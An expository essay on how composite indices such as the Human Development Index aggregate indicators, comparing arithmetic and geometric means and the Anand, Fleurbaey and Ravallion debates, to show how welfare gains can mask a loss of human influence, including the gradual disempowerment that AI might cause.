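# How composite indices let welfare gains hide lost human influence

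## How an index combines several measures into one number

A composite index is a single score computed from several measures. Governments, international bodies and newspapers use such scores to compare countries on subjects that no single statistic covers, such as competitiveness, sustainability or quality of life. The Human Development Index (HDI), one of the best known, is the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) combined measure of health, education and income. An indicator is one measured quantity in an index, such as life expectancy or voter turnout. A dimension is a group of indicators that stand for one aspect of the subject, such as health or participation. The headline score is the single figure people use to report and rank the results.

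A single number is easier to read than twenty, and rankings get news coverage. To combine several measures, an index's builders must decide how much of one thing makes up for a lack of another. If an index covers both how well people live and how much say they have over the institutions that govern them, its overall score can rise while their say shrinks. Whether it does depends partly on what changes in the country and partly on the formula the builders chose in advance.

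The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the standard manual for combining measures into an index. Its recommended procedure has ten steps, from developing a theoretical framework to designing the final charts. Four decisions matter most for whether a gain in one measure can offset a loss in another: which indicators to include, how to put them on a common scale, what weights to give them, and what formula to combine them with.

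### Choosing the indicators

Index builders first define the subject and divide it into dimensions, then look for data. The OECD handbook advises them to choose measures based on that definition, not just on what statistical offices publish. The ideal figure is often missing, so builders use a proxy, a quantity they can measure and expect to move with the one they care about. For example, if nobody knows how many employees use computers, builders may use the number who have access to one.

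Influence is harder to measure than welfare. Turnout at elections is easy to count, but it can hold steady in a country where elected officials decide less and less. Life expectancy and income track welfare much more closely. An index that covers both is therefore likely to have good data on welfare and rough data on influence, and its builders will be somewhat tempted to leave influence out. The OECD handbook warns that ignoring dimensions that are difficult to measure may lead to inappropriate policies.

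A decline in something an index does not measure cannot lower its score. The HDI, for example, has no indicator of political influence. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020. The report also recorded a decline in women's representation in parliament in 61 countries, according to a summary in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, *Global human development progress hits 35-year low; 2030 target slips to 2060* (2026). The HDI's formula does not include that decline. Readers can spot this omission by looking at the list of indicators. When an index does include an indicator of influence, the way it combines its indicators can still hide a loss, and this is harder to see.

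### Putting the indicators on a common scale

Years of life and dollars of income do not add up to anything until someone converts them to the same units. This conversion is normalisation. The commonest version, min-max scaling, places every value between 0 and 1:

normalised value = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The OECD handbook illustrates normalisation with the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations score for how well countries create and spread technology. Across the 23 countries in the example, average schooling ranged from 7.1 years in Singapore and Slovenia to 12 years in the United States. Finland had 10 years, so its normalised value is (10 − 7.1) ÷ (12 − 7.1), or 0.59.

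The minimum and maximum can be fixed in advance instead of taken from the data. For the HDI, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set the bounds for life expectancy at 20 and 85 years, so Benin's 60.8 years becomes 40.8 ÷ 65, or 0.628. Fixed bounds make it easier to follow a country over time. If the bounds come from the data, a country that hasn't changed can lose normalised points because the leader improved.

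The choice of bounds affects how much each indicator counts. On the range of 7.1 to 12 years, one extra year of schooling adds 0.20 to the normalised value. On UNDP's range of 0 to 15 years, it adds 0.07. With equal weights, an extra year of schooling would therefore make up for three times as large a fall in another indicator under the narrow range as under the wide one. Similarly, if an index builder scales political participation from the worst tyranny on record to an ideal democracy, an ordinary country's loss of participation will shift the result less than it would if the scale ran only from the lowest to the highest value among similar countries.

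### Setting the weights

Each normalised indicator then gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Most builders make them all equal. The OECD handbook notes that this is still a choice of weights, and that it may hide the lack of an agreed basis for choosing others. Equal weighting can also have unintended effects. In an index with nine indicators of welfare and one of influence, weighting the indicators equally gives influence a tenth of the total weight, while weighting the two dimensions equally gives it half.

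Index builders can set the weights in many other ways. Some ask a panel of experts to divide a budget of points among the indicators. Others derive the weights from the data using principal components analysis, a statistical technique that combines indicators that vary together into a few underlying factors. The OECD handbook lists as one weakness of this technique that it minimises the contribution of indicators that do not move with the rest. This is a serious drawback for influence. If health, income and schooling rise and fall together but a measure of influence does not move with them, the technique will tend to give that measure a small weight, even though its independence is the best reason for including it.

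No method removes the judgement. The handbook's position is that weights are "essentially value judgements", whichever procedure produces them.

### Joining them: two means

The aggregation rule is the formula that turns the weighted indicators into one score or ranking. Write x₁ to xₙ for the normalised values of n indicators and w₁ to wₙ for their weights. The weighted arithmetic mean, by far the most widespread rule, adds:

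A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The weighted geometric mean multiplies, with each weight as an exponent:

G = x₁^(w₁) × x₂^(w₂) × … × xₙ^(wₙ)

With four equally weighted indicators, A is their sum divided by four and G is the fourth root of their product.

An example from the OECD handbook shows how far apart the arithmetic and geometric means can be. On an arbitrary scale where higher is better, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on each. Both sets of scores add up to 24, so both countries have an arithmetic mean of 6, and a reader who saw only that number would think they were doing equally well. The first country's geometric mean is 2.14 (the fourth root of 21), while the second's is 6.

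The two rules also give governments different reasons to act. Let each country gain one unit on its second indicator.

| Country | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean after the gain | Geometric mean after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 21, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 2.14 | 6.25 (+4%) | 2.54 (+19%) |
| Balanced | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.25 (+4%) | 6.23 (+4%) |

Under the arithmetic mean, a one-point gain is worth the same to both countries, and the country with uneven scores would benefit just as much from going from 21 to 22 on the indicator where it already leads. Under the geometric mean, that gain would raise its overall score by only about 1%, against 19% for a one-point gain on a weak indicator. The OECD handbook concludes that geometric aggregation gives a country more incentive to improve its low scores, and that countries with low scores on some indicators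 will prefer the arithmetic mean.

The geometric mean still lets a high score on one indicator offset low scores on others. The lopsided country could match the balanced country's score of 6 with its three weak indicators still at 1, but its strong indicator would have to reach 1,296 (6 × 6 × 6 × 6), compared with 21 under the arithmetic mean. Offsetting is impossible only when an indicator is 0, because the whole product is then 0 regardless of the other scores.

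The choice of rule also changes real rankings. When the handbook ranked the 23 countries in the technology example, using equal weights both times, South Korea came fifth under the arithmetic mean and sixteenth under the geometric mean, while Belgium rose from fourteenth to ninth. Korea may have fallen because, although it was strong on patents and university enrolment, its raw figure for the spread of the internet was 4.8, against 200.2 for Finland.

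### Compensability and masking

The two means differ in compensability, the extent to which a high value in one indicator can make up for a low value in another. The trade-off rate measures this as the amount of one indicator needed to replace one lost unit of another and keep the index score unchanged. For the arithmetic mean, the rate is the ratio of the indicators' weights, so with equal weights one unit of welfare always replaces one unit of influence. For the geometric mean, the rate also depends on the country's current scores. With equal weights, a country whose welfare score is three times its influence score needs a welfare gain about three times as large as a small loss of influence to make up for it, and this rate rises as influence falls.

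People tend to choose weights to show how important each measure is, but in both of these formulas, as the OECD handbook explains, weights work as rates of exchange. Someone who gives health and political participation equal weight may mean only that both matter a great deal. Under the arithmetic mean, though, a one-point gain in either makes up for a one-point loss in the other. For weights to keep the sense of importance, a builder needs a non-compensatory rule, under which the size of an advantage on one indicator cannot make up for a disadvantage on another.

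Over time, compensability can lead to masking, in which the headline score does not show a fall in one dimension because other dimensions rose. Suppose an index gives equal weight to welfare and influence, and a country starts with 0.60 on both. Ten years later, its welfare has risen to 0.80 and its influence has fallen to 0.50. The arithmetic mean has risen from 0.60 to 0.65, and the geometric mean from 0.60 to 0.63. Under either rule, the only figure most people will ever see shows an improvement, although the country's people have lost a sixth of their measured influence.

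According to the OECD handbook, one drawback of composite indices is that they may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if the construction process is not transparent. This condition slightly understates the problem, because the headline score still goes up even when the method and the separate scores are published. Publishing them is still valuable, since it lets a careful reader find a fall in one dimension.

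### Where influence and welfare part

Human influence here means people's actual power to shape the decisions of the economic, political and cultural systems they live in. Welfare means how well people live, measured by outcomes such as health, income and education. Someone can gain one and lose the other. For example, a warehouse worker's employer might replace the entire staff with machines, in a country that taxes the machines' earnings and pays her more than her old wage. Her health care and her children's schools are as good as before. She still has her vote, but she can no longer strike or threaten to leave, and the firm has no reason to consult her. Next year's payment now depends on people who do not need her work.

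*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might cause "relative disempowerment" across a whole economy. People would keep considerable wealth but play a shrinking part in economic decisions, with growth and apparent prosperity "potentially masking the underlying shift in economic power". Economies and states have served people partly because they depended on human labour and thought. AI systems that replace people in work and in decisions would weaken that dependence, and with it the leverage of workers, consumers and voters. Because the loss could come in small steps and prove effectively irreversible, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to try to estimate how far it has gone.

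There are five main views on how to treat an estimate of human influence alongside figures for health and income. Full offsetting lets welfare gains make up for lost influence at a constant rate, as the arithmetic mean does. Partial offsetting uses the geometric mean, as the HDI does for its own three dimensions, so the lower a dimension already is, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to make up for a further loss in it. Pairwise ranking compares countries two at a time, adding up the weights of the indicators on which each is ahead and ignoring the size of the lead. A fourth approach sets a minimum that influence must reach regardless of welfare, or counts the shortfalls below such minimums. The fifth publishes influence and welfare side by side in a dashboard, a set of indicators with no joint score.

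## The case for letting gains in welfare offset lost influence

Until 2010, UNDP calculated the HDI with an arithmetic mean, which lets a gain in one component fully offset an equal loss in another. It then switched to the geometric mean. The economist Sudhir Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, argued that it should switch back. He was writing about health, schooling and income, but much of the case for the arithmetic mean applies equally to an index of welfare and influence.

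### Rates that anyone can read

With an arithmetic mean, readers can see the trade-off rate in the weights. In the earlier example, both dimensions began at 0.60 and had equal weights. The rise in welfare to 0.80 adds 0.10 to the score and the fall in influence to 0.50 subtracts 0.05, so the score rises. A critic who thinks influence matters twice as much as welfare can redo the sum with weights of two thirds and one third, which leaves the score unchanged, and both sides can then see that they disagree about the weights.

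A statistician can't split the geometric mean into a sum with one part per dimension. Its logarithm does split this way, but as Anand points out, that is different from splitting the index itself. Being able to split the index is a modest advantage if the builder publishes the separate scores anyway.

Switching to another formula doesn't remove the trade-offs either. In the same country, the geometric mean starts with a rate of one unit of welfare for one of influence and ends with a rate of 1.6 to 1 (0.80 ÷ 0.50), and most readers will never work that out. A builder could instead make the score equal to whichever dimension is lower. Then a country that halved its child deaths while its influence slipped from 0.50 to 0.49 would score lower, because no gain in welfare could make up for even that small a loss. This is also a judgement about what influence is worth, and an extreme one. Builders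 who publish no joint score avoid choosing a rate, but a government deciding between clinics and local assemblies still has to trade welfare against influence. That doesn't mean the rate should be constant, or that a statistician should set it.

Another defence appeals to people's own choices. A woman might leave a cooperative where she votes on every decision for a better-paid job with no vote. If she knew what she was giving up, an index builder who counts her as worse off substitutes his judgement for hers. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, call the rule against this the Deference Principle. It requires a measure of well-being to rank one situation at least as high as another, for a person with given preferences, exactly when she finds it at least as good. They base the principle on individual autonomy, but accept that analysts may first need to "launder" preferences,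 for example by correcting for misinformation or inconsistency.

This is a good argument against forbidding the trade, but it supports using the arithmetic mean less than it seems to. The woman's neighbour might refuse the same job at twice the pay, so any single exchange rate between welfare and influence will override one of their preferences. How willing people are to make such trades is an empirical question. The woman also chose her job, whereas a whole population can lose influence without anyone agreeing to it.

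### Anand's argument about a year of life

Anand's main objection to the geometric mean is ethical. Let L, S and Y be the normalised values of life expectancy, schooling and income, A their arithmetic mean (the old HDI) and G their geometric mean (the new one). The derivative with respect to L gives the rise in the score per unit of L, for a small gain in life expectancy:

∂A/∂L = 1/3

∂G/∂L = (1/3) × (S × Y)^(1/3) ÷ L^(2/3)

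The first is constant, while the second grows with schooling and income and shrinks as life expectancy rises. The table shows what one more year of life expectancy adds in two invented countries. It uses UNDP's current range of 20 to 85 years, so each year is 1/65 of the scale.

| Country | L | S | Y | Added to the arithmetic mean | Added to the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0051 | 0.0062 |
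| Poor | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0051 | 0.0032 |

People in both countries live equally long, yet under the geometric mean the extra year adds about twice as much to the rich country's score. Anand rejects this because it conflicts with the "universality of life claims", a principle he and Amartya Sen had defended in the 1990s, under which every human being deserves the same concern regardless of country, income or education. In 2010, for example, Zimbabwe's income per head was $176, against a minimum of $163 on UNDP's scale, so its income index was about 0.01. Anand cites a calculation by the economist Satya Chakravarty that even 50 more years of life expectancy would not have raised the country's HDI by 0.1. Martin Ravallion's estimates of the value the HDI puts on a year of life have led to a related complaint.

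The same thing happens if we replace life expectancy with influence. With two equally weighted dimensions, the geometric mean rises by ½ × √(welfare ÷ influence) for each unit of influence gained. Suppose two countries both score 0.40 on influence, but one scores 0.90 on welfare and the other 0.10. A small gain in influence raises the index by 0.75 per unit in the first country and 0.25 in the second. Under the arithmetic mean, it raises the index by 0.50 per unit in both. Someone who thinks a poor person's say should count as much as a rich person's has reason to prefer the arithmetic mean.

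Anand also objects to how the geometric mean treats zeros. In 2010, UNDP defended the new formula partly by arguing that changes in any dimension should not "go unnoticed". Anand's counterexample is a country that scores 0.5 on the life expectancy index and 0.4 and 0 on the other two. If its life expectancy score rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0.

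This problem has already come up with a measure of political influence. UNDP's Gender Inequality Index, which combines women's reproductive health, schooling, seats in parliament and work, uses geometric means, and some parliaments had no women. UNDP entered 0.1% for them, partly because women there "do have some kind of political influence". Anand asks why it chose 0.1% over 0.01% or 0.001%. The choice matters because the index multiplies women's share of seats by the share of women with secondary education and takes the square root, so entering a value a hundred times smaller would make that part of the women's score ten times smaller.

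Anand does not support full offsetting in general. For the disadvantages women face, he drops the arithmetic mean in favour of the harmonic mean, which puts more weight on low values. If women have half as much as men in one dimension, the same in a second and one and a half times as much in a third, the arithmetic mean of the three ratios is 1, which looks like equality, while the harmonic mean is 0.82. He also criticises the Gender Inequality Index for mixing indicators of well-being with indicators of empowerment, which UNDP had kept in separate indices in 1995. His argument is about how to average an index of welfare and influence once someone has decided to build it, but he might well advise against building it.

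### Fleurbaey's reply

In *On Human Development Indicators* (2018), a discussion paper for UNDP, the economist Marc Fleurbaey defended the geometric mean against the charge of bias. He separates how much good an extra year does the person who lives it from how much priority that person should have. Anyone offered another year of life would rather spend it with the income and schooling found in Italy than with those in Zimbabwe. The year therefore does more good in Italy, and a measure of how well a country is doing should reflect that. Priority applies later, when someone combines the countries into a judgement about the world, and the worse-off should then count for more. Within a single country, both versions of the HDI treat everyone's years alike, because life expectancy is an average over the whole population.

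In both of the table's invented countries, the extra year raises the geometric mean by about 0.85%. If a world score counted equal percentage gains equally, the year would be worth the same in each country, and with any stronger priority for low scorers it would be worth more in the poor one. That seems to me to answer the charge of bias, provided that somebody takes the second step and computes a world score. UNDP publishes a list of countries but no world score, and Fleurbaey concedes that readers may mistake the list for a world score.

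His reply is less convincing for influence than for length of life. A year of life is worth more when living conditions are better, because people spend the year in those conditions. A say in government isn't obviously worth more to people who are already comfortable. Hungry people may need it more, since it can help them get food relief. Fleurbaey also argues for the geometric mean on the grounds that development should be balanced. This argument applies better to influence, because it makes a dimension more urgent the further it lags behind the rest.

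He proposes that index builders who use the geometric mean set the zero at a level so catastrophic that nothing else matters. That is plausible for life expectancy, but it is hard to say where such a level would lie for influence, because people with no political rights still live better with clean water than without it. If zero influence means no rights, the arithmetic mean describes their situation better.

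### Weighing by people's own preferences

Fleurbaey would base the choice of formula on asking people how they weigh the dimensions of their own lives, and how far they think success in one can replace success in another. He doesn't think economists should settle the choice by "armchair philosophy". Under his approach, different countries, and even different people, could have different weights.

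He shows that countries can still be compared when their people weight the dimensions differently. Suppose the people of one country give influence a weight of 0.2 and the people of another give it 0.8. Both countries go from 0.60 on each dimension to 0.80 on welfare and 0.50 on influence. The first country's score rises from 0.60 to 0.74, and the second's falls to 0.56. A score of 0.74 means that, by their own weights, the first country's people are doing as well as they would with 0.74 on both dimensions.

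Equivalent income applies the same idea to individuals. *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, 2015) proposed it as an alternative to comparing people by their reported satisfaction. A person's equivalent income is the income that, combined with the best level of everything else, she would consider as good as what she has now. In the example below, two people start with the same income and the same limited say in how their town is run. Then both get a raise of 5,000 and lose some of that say.

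| | Income | What they would pay for a full say | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before | 30,000 | 2,000 | 28,000 |
| Ana, after | 35,000 | 4,000 | 31,000 |
| Ben, before | 30,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Ben, after | 35,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |

Ana is better off by 3,000 and Ben is worse off by 5,000, although the same things happened to both. An index with a single trade-off rate would give them the same result. Choosing a full say as the reference level affects how Ana compares with Ben, but not whether each has gained or lost.

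Researchers can estimate such figures. Decancq and colleagues showed how to derive the necessary preferences from life-satisfaction surveys, and illustrated the method with Russian data for 1995 to 2003. *Does going beyond income make a difference* calculated equivalent incomes for European countries using health, unemployment, housing quality, crime and environmental quality, but did not include political influence.

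Adding a measure of influence to an index would be harder than adding housing. One vote rarely decides an election, so a person might sensibly sell hers for very little, but if everyone sold, the buyer would control the government. Asking people how much they value their own influence therefore misses most of what they would lose together. A survey would have to ask about everyone's influence at once, and respondents would need a fair idea of what happens to welfare in places where people have no influence.

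### When an additive score exists

Adding indicators together also has a mathematical condition. According to the OECD handbook, it is valid if and only if the indicators are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that the trade-off between any two does not depend on the level of the others. The handbook calls this a very strong condition and gives the example of acidifying gases, which together can harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects.

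We can test this condition for influence with the warehouse worker whose employer replaced her with a machine and who now lives on a state payment. She might accept a longer wait for medical treatment in exchange for a larger payment. If she and people like her have influence, they can defend the payment next year, so it is worth a fairly long wait. If they have none, the government can cut it at any time, so she should accept only a shorter wait. The trade-off between income and health depends on influence, so the condition fails.

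A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that this counts influence twice. If a lack of influence leads to cuts, the cuts will appear in the welfare indicators when they happen, and until then the index should count influence only for its own sake. Independence becomes plausible when influence is defined this narrowly. But the score then describes only the present year, so two countries can get the same score even if people in only one of them could defend their standard of living. If lost influence is as hard to recover as *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, people will no longer be able to do much about a fall in welfare by the time it shows up in the index.

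This form of the condition rules nothing out when welfare and influence are the only dimensions, because there is no third for their trade-off to depend on. An additive score then also requires the Thomsen condition, and Gonzales's *Additive Utility Without Solvability on All Components* gives an example in which independence holds but the Thomsen condition is not guaranteed. Suppose people judge that a rise in welfare from 0.40 to 0.50 makes up for a fall in influence from 0.50 to 0.40, and that a rise in welfare from 0.50 to 0.65 makes up for a fall in influence from 0.60 to 0.50. Under the Thomsen condition, a rise in welfare from 0.40 to 0.65 must then make up for the whole fall in influence from 0.60 to 0.40. People's real preferences might not fit this requirement, even though it sounds reasonable.

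If an index failed these tests, that would be no reason to prefer the geometric mean, which ranks countries exactly as a sum of logarithms does and so needs the same conditions. Unlike the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean also assumes that each normalised point is worth the same at every level. UNDP had already dropped this assumption for income in the old HDI by taking the logarithm first, so that an extra dollar counted for less in a rich country. An index builder could treat influence similarly, so that losing the last of it counts for more than losing the first. The index would still be a sum, but the rate at which welfare gains offset lost influence would no longer be constant.

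### A linear score as a target

Governments treat indices as goals. In 2005 India's president, Abdul Kalam, urged the country to climb from 127th place on the HDI to 20th. Engineer, King and Roy (2005), in *The human development index as a criterion for optimal planning*, modelled a planner whose only goal is to maximise the old, additive HDI. The planner divides national output between education, health and all other consumption. The best strategy is to cut other consumption to the minimum the model allows and spend the rest on schools and health care.

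The model also shows that a large weight can have little effect on policy. Income makes up a third of the index, but if better health and schooling do not raise output, the planner has no way to raise income, so its weight does not affect the planner's choices. Similarly, the weight on influence would not affect the choices of a government that had no practical way to increase it.

Engineer and colleagues show what happens to consumption, which earns no points because it is not in the index. Influence would earn points if it were included, but a linear score would protect it only as long as a government couldn't earn more points elsewhere by reducing it. Suppose a country scores 0.40 on both welfare and influence, and its government can gain 0.015 of welfare for every 0.01 of influence it takes away, perhaps by cancelling consultations that slow down building projects. With equal weights,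 each such step adds 0.0025 to the arithmetic mean. The gain never shrinks, so the government gets the highest score by continuing until welfare reaches 1.00 and influence reaches 0, which raises the index from 0.40 to 0.50.

Changing the weights can reverse the problem but does not remove it. If influence gets more than 60% of the weight, the same steps lower the score, and the government would score best by giving up welfare for influence for as long as it can. In practice, each further gain in welfare usually requires giving up more influence, which can stop a government from trading influence for welfare early on. With equal weights, the trade stops raising the score when giving up 0.01 of influence adds only 0.01 of welfare. But cheap machine labour of the kind *Gradual Disempowerment* describes would delay that point by reducing the influence given up for each gain in welfare.

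A defender can fairly say that the index is meant to measure and not to steer, and that no government maximises a single number. The formula still affects how much influence a government can trade for welfare before its score stops improving. In the example, the geometric mean peaks at an influence of 0.33 and a welfare of 0.50. Beyond that point, the government gains 0.015 of welfare for each 0.01 of influence lost, which is too little to keep the score from falling.

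## The case for partial offsetting in the Human Development Index

UNDP first published the HDI in 1990. Critics objected early on that its arithmetic mean treated health, education and income as perfect substitutes, so that a gain in one could fully offset a loss in another. The method nevertheless changed little for twenty years. Sagar and Najam (1998), two of those critics, noted that only the 1991 report had significantly changed the calculation. For the index's twentieth anniversary, Kovacevic (2010) reviewed two decades of criticism for UNDP in *Review of HDI Critiques and Potential Improvements* and proposed a modified index.

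That year UNDP switched to the geometric mean. Rodríguez, who headed research at the UNDP office that produces the reports, defended the switch in a blog post with the example of a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic. He argued that such a country should emphasize health more than it would have without the epidemic. Under the geometric mean, but not the arithmetic mean, a point of health is worth more after the epidemic than before it. The same reasoning applies to a country whose people have just lost much of their influence.

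### The formula in force

In its 2025 technical notes, UNDP scales four indicators between fixed bounds.

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
| National income per head | $100 | $75,000 |

UNDP chose 20 years because no country in the twentieth century had a lower life expectancy. The $100 minimum allows for subsistence farming and other production that official statistics miss, and income above $75,000 earns a country nothing more. UNDP also takes the natural logarithm of income before scaling it, as it did in the old HDI. It then combines the three dimensions:

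HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

Kuwait is a good test, because its people are rich and long-lived but its adults have had little schooling. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* lists a life expectancy of 80.4 years, expected schooling of 15.9 years for children, average schooling of 7.6 years for adults, and an income of $56,612 per head.

health = (80.4 − 20) ÷ 65 = 0.929

education = (15.9 ÷ 18 + 7.6 ÷ 15) ÷ 2 = 0.695

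income = ln(56,612 ÷ 100) ÷ ln(75,000 ÷ 100) = 0.958

The arithmetic mean of Kuwait's three scores is 0.861 and the geometric mean is 0.852, which is the HDI that UNDP published. Kuwait's weak schooling therefore lowers its score by about 1% relative to the arithmetic mean. Benin scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, and using the geometric mean lowers its overall score by about 2%, from 0.525 to 0.515. The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the gap widens as the scores become more uneven, but it is small for most countries.

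The education score is an arithmetic mean of expected schooling for children and average schooling among adults. UNDP chose this mean so that high expected schooling could fully offset low adult schooling, reasoning that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are working hard to get every child into school. The HDI therefore allows full offsetting within a dimension but only partial offsetting between dimensions. An index builder who wants the geometric mean to limit how far other gains can offset lost influence needs to make influence a separate dimension. If she instead takes the arithmetic mean of voter turnout and internet access to form a "connected society" dimension, gains in internet access will fully offset falls in turnout before the geometric mean is applied.

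### The price of a year of life

Ravallion, an economist who then directed research at the World Bank, examined the new formula in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010). He calculated how much extra income per head would keep a country's HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. This amount is the price the formula implies for a year of life, which no Human Development Report had ever discussed.

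*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) reports that the HDI implicitly valued an extra year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, $5.51 in Liberia, which had the next lowest value, and up to about $9,000 in the richest countries. As a share of average income, that is less than 0.3% in Zimbabwe, 1.7% in Liberia and about 10% in rich countries. If Zimbabwe's government had adopted a policy that raised average income by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year, the country's HDI would have risen. The HDI of a poor country whose health system collapsed could similarly rise with even slight economic growth.

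UNDP had changed several things at once in 2010, including the bounds and some of the indicators, so it is worth separating their effects. With logged income, the price of a year of life under each mean is:

arithmetic: income × ln(maximum income ÷ minimum income) ÷ (maximum life expectancy − minimum)

geometric: income × ln(income ÷ minimum income) ÷ (life expectancy − minimum)

In the arithmetic version, only the first term, income, varies between countries. The logarithm therefore makes a year of life worth the same share of income everywhere, 10.2% with today's bounds. Without the logarithm, a year would be worth the same number of dollars everywhere. Average income in the richest country in 2010 was 460 times that in the poorest, so the logarithm alone would have made a year of life worth 460 times as many dollars in the richest country.

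Ravallion's ratio was over 17,000. The remaining factor of about 37 comes from the geometric mean. The geometric price divided by the arithmetic price equals the country's income score divided by its health score. Switching to the geometric mean therefore lowers the price of a year of life wherever a country scores lower on income than on health. Ravallion found that it lowered the price in all but eight of 169 countries.

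When Ravallion applied the new bounds with the old arithmetic mean, he found no large drop, so the bounds alone did not cause the fall. But they made the geometric mean's effect much worse at the bottom of the scale. Zimbabwe's income was only $13 above the minimum, so one more dollar per head would have raised its income score by about 7%. If UNDP had set the minimum at $100, as it does now, instead of $163, the price of a year of life in Zimbabwe would have been nearly $4, still only about 2% of income.

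With current data, the price of an extra year of life expectancy in Benin is $339 under the geometric mean and $388 under the arithmetic mean. The effect Ravallion found remains, but it is much weaker when income is well above the index's minimum.

### UNDP's defence

Rodríguez replied that Ravallion was misreading the HDI. He wrote that it is an index of capabilities, meaning the conditions people have for building a life they find worthwhile, rather than a measure of how much people value things. The trade-off rate compares how much income and health add to those capabilities. Income adds a lot when people lack food and shelter and very little once they have them, so a dollar counts for far more in Zimbabwe than in Qatar. He also rejected other critics' phrase "value of life", because an extra year of life is not an extra life.

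Rodríguez is right that the 51 cents was never UNDP's opinion of what a year of a Zimbabwean's life is worth. But the capability reading does not justify the figure, because it is hard to believe that 52 cents a year widened anyone's options as much as a year of life did. He also relied on the diminishing value of income, but the old HDI already included that through the logarithm, so it can't explain why the implied price of a year of life fell in 2010.

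Ravallion, in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, made this point and added that the weight on longevity had fallen. In Benin today, for example, a small gain in the health score adds 18% less to the HDI than it would under the arithmetic mean, because the country's overall score is 18% below its health score. He also thought UNDP's position was inconsistent, because anyone who objects to perfect substitution is objecting to a trade-off rate and can't then call it a mistake to calculate one.

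Rodríguez's epidemic example is more convincing. Suppose Benin's life expectancy fell by ten years and nothing else changed. Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life would still be worth $388. Under the geometric mean, its value would rise from $339 to $450. The geometric mean thus gives more weight to a dimension that falls behind the others, as UNDP wanted. In Zimbabwe, people also had short lives, but income had fallen even further behind, so the formula gave nearly all the priority to income.

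Ravallion had the opposite complaint about schooling, which he thought the new HDI valued at many times its economic return. In Benin, where education is the weakest dimension, the formula values an extra year of adult schooling at about $1,170 per head, or 31% of income. An arithmetic mean would value it at about $840. A geometric mean places a higher value on gains in whichever dimension lags, and that value can be too high as well as too low.

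In 2011, Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, all members of the team behind the 2010 report, defended the new formula and reviewed older criticisms in the *Journal of Economic Inequality*. Ravallion answered them in a four-page note, *The human development index*, and his original paper appeared in a journal in 2012. By then neither side defended perfect substitution. Ravallion had called it a "dubious feature" and said it was a shame that UNDP had taken twenty years to fix it. They disagreed about which form of partial offsetting to use and whether each of its trade-off rates had to be defensible.

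Ravallion also wanted UNDP to state the rates openly. UNDP (2011) told the UN's statisticians about a new online tool that let readers build their own index by choosing the indicators, dimensions and weights. The tool helps someone who disagrees with the weights, but not a reader who doesn't know that the index values a year of life at 51 cents.

### African scores and country rankings

The dispute became public because of the new formula's effect on African scores. Aid Watch's *The First Law of Development Stats*, a blog post by the development economists Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi, accused UNDP of unintentionally making the region look worse than it was. The formula penalised countries that had decent life expectancy and schooling but very low income, which earlier reports had held up as successes. The biggest losers were Zimbabwe, Liberia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Burundi,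 Madagascar, Malawi, Niger and Togo, all in sub-Saharan Africa.

Rodríguez answered that the region's average HDI was 0.389, which was 62.3% of the world average, compared with 64.1% under the old formula. He considered this difference of 1.8 percentage points too small to matter. He also pointed out that six of the ten countries that had improved most since 2000 were African, which would be unexpected if the index were biased against Africa. Ravallion changed only the type of mean, holding all the data constant, and found a sizeable downward revision for countries with low HDIs.

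These findings are compatible because Rodríguez compared Africa with a world average that the geometric mean had also lowered, while Ravallion looked at each country's own score. A regional average can also hide large falls in a few countries. Rodríguez's stronger point was that a formula should be judged on its principles, regardless of which countries look worse as a result. If the geometric mean is right, the old scores were too high for countries with uneven development. But the size of the correction depended on how close a country's income happened to be to the minimum on UNDP's scale.

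Changing the formula moved rankings less than scores. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compared UNDP's formula with Ravallion's proposed alternatives and found that they largely agreed on the order of countries. Recalculating UNDP's 2025 index with the arithmetic mean, using its rounded figures for the countries ranked 51st to 62nd, leaves most of these twelve in the same order. Kuwait overtakes Türkiye, and Panama overtakes Saint Kitts and Nevis. Only Brunei moves far, from joint tenth of the twelve to about fifth. It has the maximum score of 1 for income but only 0.69 for education.

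The two means rank countries similarly partly because health, education and income tend to rise together, so few countries have scores as uneven as Brunei's. If influence replaced one of these dimensions, and some rich countries gave their people very little of it, the choice of mean could change the ranking much more.

### Ravallion's alternative

Ravallion suggested an index developed by Satya Chakravarty, which raises each normalised value to a power before averaging:

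C = (health^r + education^r + income^r) ÷ 3, with r between 0 and 1

When r is 1, the index is the arithmetic mean of its dimensions. When r is smaller, each further point in a dimension adds less than the one before, so a country raises its score more by improving its weaker dimensions. Each dimension's contribution depends only on its own level, so Anand's objection that a year of life counts for more where income and schooling are higher does not apply.

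Ravallion's version also doesn't take the log of income, because the power already makes extra income count for less. The table shows the price of a year of life in Benin and Kuwait under the three formulas, with UNDP's 2025 bounds and r set to one half for illustration.

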